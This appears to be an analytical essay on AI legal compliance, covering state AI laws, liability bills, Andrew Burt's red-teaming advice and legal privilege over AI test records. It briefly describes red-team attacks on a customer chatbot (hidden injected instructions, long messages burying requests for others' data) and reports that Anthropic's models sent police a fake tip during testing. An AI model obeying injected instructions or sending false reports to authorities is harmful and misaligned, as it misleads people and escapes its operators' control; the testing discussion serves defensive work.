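In *Why the Compliance Burden on AI Is Increasing* (March 2025), the Luminos team expected little new federal law but thought state rules and the EU's AI Act would still impose more duties on companies, particularly on testing for bias. It cited New York City's Local Law 144, already in force, which requires annual bias audits of AI hiring tools. The team also expected new California privacy regulations to make companies tell people before using automated decision-making on them, disclose how they test for bias, and offer a way to opt out.

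Such rules can address harm that general law misses. A rejected applicant would learn from a notice that the employer had used software to evaluate her, and an annual audit could reveal skewed results before anyone complains. The House bill would have stopped states from enforcing these requirements because human recruiters face no equivalent ones. The rules also do little without enforcement. The team warned of fines and lawsuits but gave no example of New York City penalizing an employer.

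Burt made a similar forecast on the Red Clover Advisors podcast in 2026. "I very wholeheartedly expect federal inaction," he said, referring to legislation. He expected a patchwork of state laws instead, as had happened with privacy, and did not welcome it.

The Trump administration had tried to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws with an executive order. But a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. For federal law to override state law, which is called preemption, Congress normally has to pass a statute or authorize a regulation. Burt wished the administration "good luck" and said that only Congress could stop the patchwork. He accepted that some state legislatures might hesitate to defy the White House. The podcast's co-host, Justin Daniels, had just described a Georgia state senator who had to contend with the order while working on a bill about AI and children.

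Burt's counterexample was Texas, which has an AI act despite its usual reluctance to go against a Republican administration. But Texas passed its act in June 2025, months before the order. The act is evidence that a Republican legislature will regulate AI, but little evidence of whether one would defy the president to do so.

Burt said regulators have few resources and can't keep up with the technology, so the best they can do is tell companies to examine the risks of each use, document and address them, and bring in outside experts. He said regulators already work this way in health privacy, bank models and car safety. New York City's audits broadly fit that description. Such regulation would also create work for a company like his, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

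Burt thinks a huge fine would wake companies up, and he said it might come from a state with an early AI law. California's suit against OpenAI could have that effect, but the state brought it under two general laws.

Burt's forecast of inaction by Congress had held up as of October 2026, but the executive branch had taken some action. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, according to Stanciuc. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

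The administration said it preferred lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Burt also expects liability to make companies more careful, but Bessent was talking about the companies that build AI, and Burt thinks most of the risk lies in how companies use it. Bessent's policy also depends on having somebody to sue. If Weil is right about the gaps in current law, lawsuits alone will not keep agents safe, and new statutes will be needed. Congress would have to pass them, because the administration has been discouraging the states from doing so.

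The bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A plaintiff could then base a case on the developer's conduct, without having to show that a program intended to break in. Several senators from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when those models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

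Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That is close to the rule Herbosch prefers, and injured people would no longer have to prove carelessness, which is difficult. Thorough testing, which Burt recommends, would still reduce harm and the number of claims, but a developer could no longer defeat a claim by showing that it had been careful.

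## Testing, documentation and legal privilege as a defence

Trahan's bill is only a draft, and a company accused of negligence can still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Burt advises companies on how to take that care with an AI system and how to prove it afterwards. He has had the same aim since 2020 but has changed his method several times, as companies moved from scoring models to chatbots and then to agents.

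At first the method was mostly to get lawyers and data scientists working together early. Burt told Vanian (2021), in *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, that it was "bad practice to wait until something bad happens to think about risk." He told VentureBeat that clients were coming to the firm before any lawsuit to work out what could go wrong and how to limit it. He pointed to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, as a framework they could already use.

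### Choosing what to test

By 2024 Burt's main tool was red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find and fix its weaknesses. He summarized his approach in ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), writing that riskier systems need more testing, and often outside testers. A company should choose its tests by asking which harms are "most likely to cause the greatest liability", and he calls these harms degradation objectives. The abstract of his magazine article *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (Burt, 2024) gives bias and privacy as examples.

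Suppose a phone company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about bills and contracts. The chatbot talks to the public and no employee checks its answers, so it ranks above an internal tool that drafts notes for staff. It would rank higher still if it could issue refunds.

The company's lawyers, engineers and customer-service managers then list the harms that worry them. *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024), published by Burt's then firm, ZwillGen, suggests several that could apply to the chatbot. It might reveal personal data, as a popular South Korean chatbot did before its operator shut it down. It might work out where a customer is after the company has told her that it can't. It might serve some groups worse than others, or make false statements about the company's terms.

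Nobody can test for everything, so the company has to rank these harms. Burt's summary gives no formula, but the company could use materiality, which is impact multiplied by probability. Suppose the chatbot handles two million conversations a year. If it leaks another customer's data once in a million conversations, at a cost of $50,000 each time, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. If it misstates the cancellation terms once in 500 conversations, at $40 each time, the expected cost is $160,000 a year. On these figures, misstated terms warrant at least as much testing as leaks, although a regulator's fine for a leak could reverse the order.

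Testers then attack the chatbot by hand and with software. The abstract of Burt's article mentions code injection and content exhaustion, which here could mean hiding instructions in a message or burying a request for someone else's bill in a very long one. Other testers ask about cancellation in many different wordings. All the testers record the question, the answer, the model version and the seriousness of any error in the same format, so that engineers can compare results. The engineers fix what they can, and the testers ask the same questions again. They repeat the tests after later updates, because an update can make the chatbot fail tests it previously passed.

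Choosing tests by liability gives lower priority to harms that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. The firm's guide is broader than Burt's summary here. It defines degradation objectives as "the most concerning harms the system might cause" and includes reputational damage with no direct link to the law. Testing can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### What the records prove

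The Luminos team writes in *Old Laws Still Apply*, its post on the Pieces case, that when a company faces legal action over AI, the other side's lawyers typically ask, "What did you do to prevent this?" The team considers evidence of good faith the first defense. It wants companies to be able to show how they tested a system, which standards they followed and what they did to limit the harm when it failed.

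How much test records help a defendant depends on the claim. In a negligence case over a missed tumor, the developer's records bear directly on whether it took reasonable care. Good faith helps less against a claim of deceptive advertising, because the customer was misled either way, though it may persuade an attorney general to settle on easier terms. It helps even less in a disparate-impact case, where an employer needs the test results themselves.

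Keeping no records is also risky. According to *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm CDF Labor Law, if an employer fails to keep data on a hiring tool's effects, a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer from the missing data that the effects were bad.

But records also show what a company knew. Suppose the phone company's testers find in March that the chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to cancel when the contract gives them 14, and the company launches it in April anyway. The test log is then the best evidence against the company. Even its list of degradation objectives could hurt its defence, because the list names harms the company foresaw. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, three lawyers from Burt's former firm, acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that this risk gives companies a reason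 not to write things down.

The best solution is to fix the chatbot or record a good reason for not changing it. A company that tests thoroughly and then ignores the results may be worse off in court than one that tested less.

### Where privilege stops

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to give an opponent confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. If the phone company's lawyer orders the tests to advise the company on its liability, the company may be able to withhold the report from a customer who sues. Burt's 2024 summary presents this as an advantage of hiring a firm that has both lawyers and data scientists.

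Eichen and colleagues explain the limits of privilege. Most courts ask whether the main purpose was legal advice or business. Tests that help a lawyer advise on discrimination law have a good chance of protection, but a lawyer's involvement alone does not protect routine performance checks. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts. The customer's lawyer may not get the report, but she can question an engineer under oath about the wrong cancellation terms, even if the engineer learned of them only from the report. The company can also lose the protection by showing the report to outsiders or to employees who don't need it.

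Courts do not treat communications as privileged just because they are labelled that way. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) cites a case over a data breach at Premera, in which a security firm was already at work when Premera hired outside lawyers. The firm went on doing the same work, but began reporting to the lawyers and marking its communications "privileged". The court did not accept that these changes made the work privileged.

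For these reasons, Eichen and colleagues recommend two separate sets of tests, one for business purposes and one for legal advice, preferably run by different teams and vendors. They take the idea from the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and kept the lawyers' investigation privileged.

When they wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming. A closely related ruling came in May 2026, in Derek Mobley's discrimination suit against Workday. The applicants wanted the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not sent the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She said that the raw data behind an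 analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can be. In June the district judge called her decision "well-reasoned" and let it stand, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

The ruling supports Burt's advice to test under privilege, but it also shows that this conflicts with his advice to keep records as a defense. Workday kept its results secret partly because it had not argued in court that the tests proved its tools unbiased. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that makes that argument puts the privilege at risk. The phone company therefore can't tell a jury that its chatbot passed 1,500 tests and then refuse to produce them. It has to decide which records it may later want to show, including some embarrassing failures, and keep those outside the privileged work.

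### Automated review and the Heppner ruling

Burt then automated much of the review. In July 2025, his company and ZwillGen launched the ZwillGen Law Library, a set of risk assessments that ZwillGen's lawyers wrote for the Luminos platform. The assessments can run bias tests, identify low-risk systems before any legal review and flag the others for a lawyer. In *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library*, Burt (2025) said this could cut reviews from weeks or months to days or even hours.

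Burt has called the underlying difficulty "a math problem". Suppose three lawyers have to review 600 AI systems at two days each. The reviews would take 1,200 working days, but three people have only about 690 in a year. If the software clears 70% of the systems, the lawyers can review the remaining 180 in 360 days. But if one in twenty of the cleared systems is actually risky, 21 risky systems go into use without a lawyer's review. Burt's announcement gives no error rate for the sorting.

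He also told customers that they could "assert legal privilege over every step in the process." But courts decide whether privilege applies, and a ruling seven months later showed one way such a claim can fail.

Bradley Heppner, an executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense, and later shared them with the lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties, and that he had not used Claude to get legal advice from it. The judge also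 found that sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares for expected litigation. *The Impact of Using Generative AI on Maintaining Privilege* (Rosenfeld, Sparks and Wrocherinsky, 2026) reports that a Michigan court granted this protection the same month to a woman who had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The doctrine is unlikely to give much protection to the testing Burt recommends, since he wants companies to do it before anyone threatens to sue.

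*Heppner* involved a man asking an AI system for help rather than a company testing one, but it still rules out some ways that companies testing through software might claim privilege, at least before judges who follow it. Running an assessment on a platform is not the same as consulting a lawyer, and sending the results to a lawyer later does not make them privileged. The vendor's terms also matter, although a business contract with strict confidentiality would put a company in a better position than Heppner. The ruling does not decide whether privilege covers software tests that a lawyer orders and uses. Rakoff said that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an expert working for the lawyer.

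An earlier ruling concerned material closer to a red team's daily work. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a court refused to treat a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as privileged, although a lawyer had apparently been involved in making it. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts this with *Workday*, where lawyers had actively guided the testing, and concludes that privilege depends on lawyers being really involved.

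This is a problem for the Law Library. Its main attraction is that lawyers don't have to look at every system, but the less they do, the harder it will be to call the work legal advice. ZwillGen's lawyers wrote the forms, and a company could argue that a completed form applies their advice. That argument seems strongest when the software flags a system and a lawyer then examines it, and weakest when the software clears a system without a lawyer. Burt also advertised that "every part of an AI risk assessment can occur in one place", while his former colleagues recommend keeping legal and business testing apart.

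### The cost of secrecy

Privileged testing can hide risks from the people who bear them. Workday says in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, and Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege, so the applicants suing the company can't see the results. Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from the customers. Some of the third parties that the applicants subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The applicants did get some of Workday's federal employment filings, which may show what the company knew about unequal results.

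The usual reply is that companies would test less and write less down if every finding could become evidence. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry, that liability discourages developers from looking for new risks. Privilege would be a partial remedy.

Experience in cybersecurity casts doubt on that reply. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, argue that pursuing privilege limits what companies document and learn when they respond to a cyberattack. The effect on AI testing may be smaller, because a lawsuit is a more immediate threat after an attack than before a product launch. But the advice on AI testing is similar. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible, from red teaming to regulators or the public, and to keep the group that sees the results small. If the phone company followed this advice, an engineer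 working on its next chatbot might never learn why the last one failed.

In his 2024 summary and 2025 announcement, Burt treats privilege only as a benefit. The case for privilege is much stronger for a lawyer's advice than for test results that affect other people. A law could require companies to publish the results of a bias audit and still leave the lawyer's advice confidential.

### Ordinary users

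On the Red Clover Advisors podcast in 2026, Burt criticized companies that rely on red teaming, which he had promoted two years earlier. He said lawyers tell him that their data scientists do red teaming and have safeguards, "so we're fine", and he called this "terrible". He argued that red teams focus on malicious users and pay far less attention to good-faith users, who he suggested account for about 80% of interactions, and that safeguards can apply only very basic rules because they have to work in real time without slowing the model down. He said the two together give "90 or 80% coverage" and leave huge risks.

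These figures seem to be off the cuff, and he didn't say what the coverage was a share of. His point doesn't depend on them. A tester who tries to steal data from the phone company's chatbot may never ask how to cancel a contract. If the chatbot gets that question wrong once in 500 times, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* independent tries is:

1 − (499/500)ⁿ

With 500 tries the chance is about 63%, and it takes about 1,500 to reach 95%. Software can easily run that many, which is a good argument for automated testing whatever its effect on privilege.

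Other practitioners had already reached a similar view of ordinary use. The law firm DLA Piper wrote that people using a language model as intended are much more likely than attackers to trigger a harmful response. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Burt's former firm also did some testing of this kind. One example in its 2024 guide is a chatbot that gives a user directions to the nearest McDonald's when she has never said where she is, and a user could ask for those directions without bad intentions.

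So Burt's complaint applies to a narrow kind of red teaming, and part of the problem is that people use the term for different things. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, noted that despite the term's prominence in policy and corporate messaging, there were still significant questions about what it meant and what role red teaming could play in regulation. Microsoft has since given a fairly definite answer for its own products, with a framework that covers the weakness testers found, the steps to reproduce it and its impact. A company that says only that it "did red teaming" still tells a court or a customer very little.

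### Governance debt

Better tests are of little use if nobody has the power to act on the results. Burt said on the podcast that many companies hand AI to a committee drawn from legal, privacy, security, product and other teams, and that these committees are too slow. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in software create later, and he coined "governance debt" for what builds up when companies adopt AI faster than their committees can deal with its risks. One company told him that 15 people had to approve its purchase of his own product, so he had a personal reason to dislike the delay.

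Burt recommends keeping everyone involved but putting one or two people at top-executive level in charge, with a budget and the authority to move fast. He says members of the committees he sees are often too junior to win an argument with the head of product, whose job is to get things out quickly. Jodi Daniels, the podcast's co-host, said she typically sees senior people on these committees, though she agreed that there are too many of them, and neither she nor Burt offered figures.

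Burt would usually give the job to a lawyer with technical knowledge, though he admitted that being a lawyer biases him. He cites the precedent of the chief privacy officer, a post that gave technical lawyers real authority when companies began collecting data on a large scale. He has also seen companies give the job to their security chief. Whoever gets it, he first advises legal and privacy staff to sit down with the engineers and find out what they test and write down.

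A single lead can approve a bad system as quickly as a good one, and faces the same pressure to launch as everyone else. She would also be an obvious witness in a lawsuit, and privilege over the test report would not stop the other side from asking what she knew about the chatbot before she approved it. Burt would probably accept that, since he told the podcast that part of accountability is knowing "who to blame".
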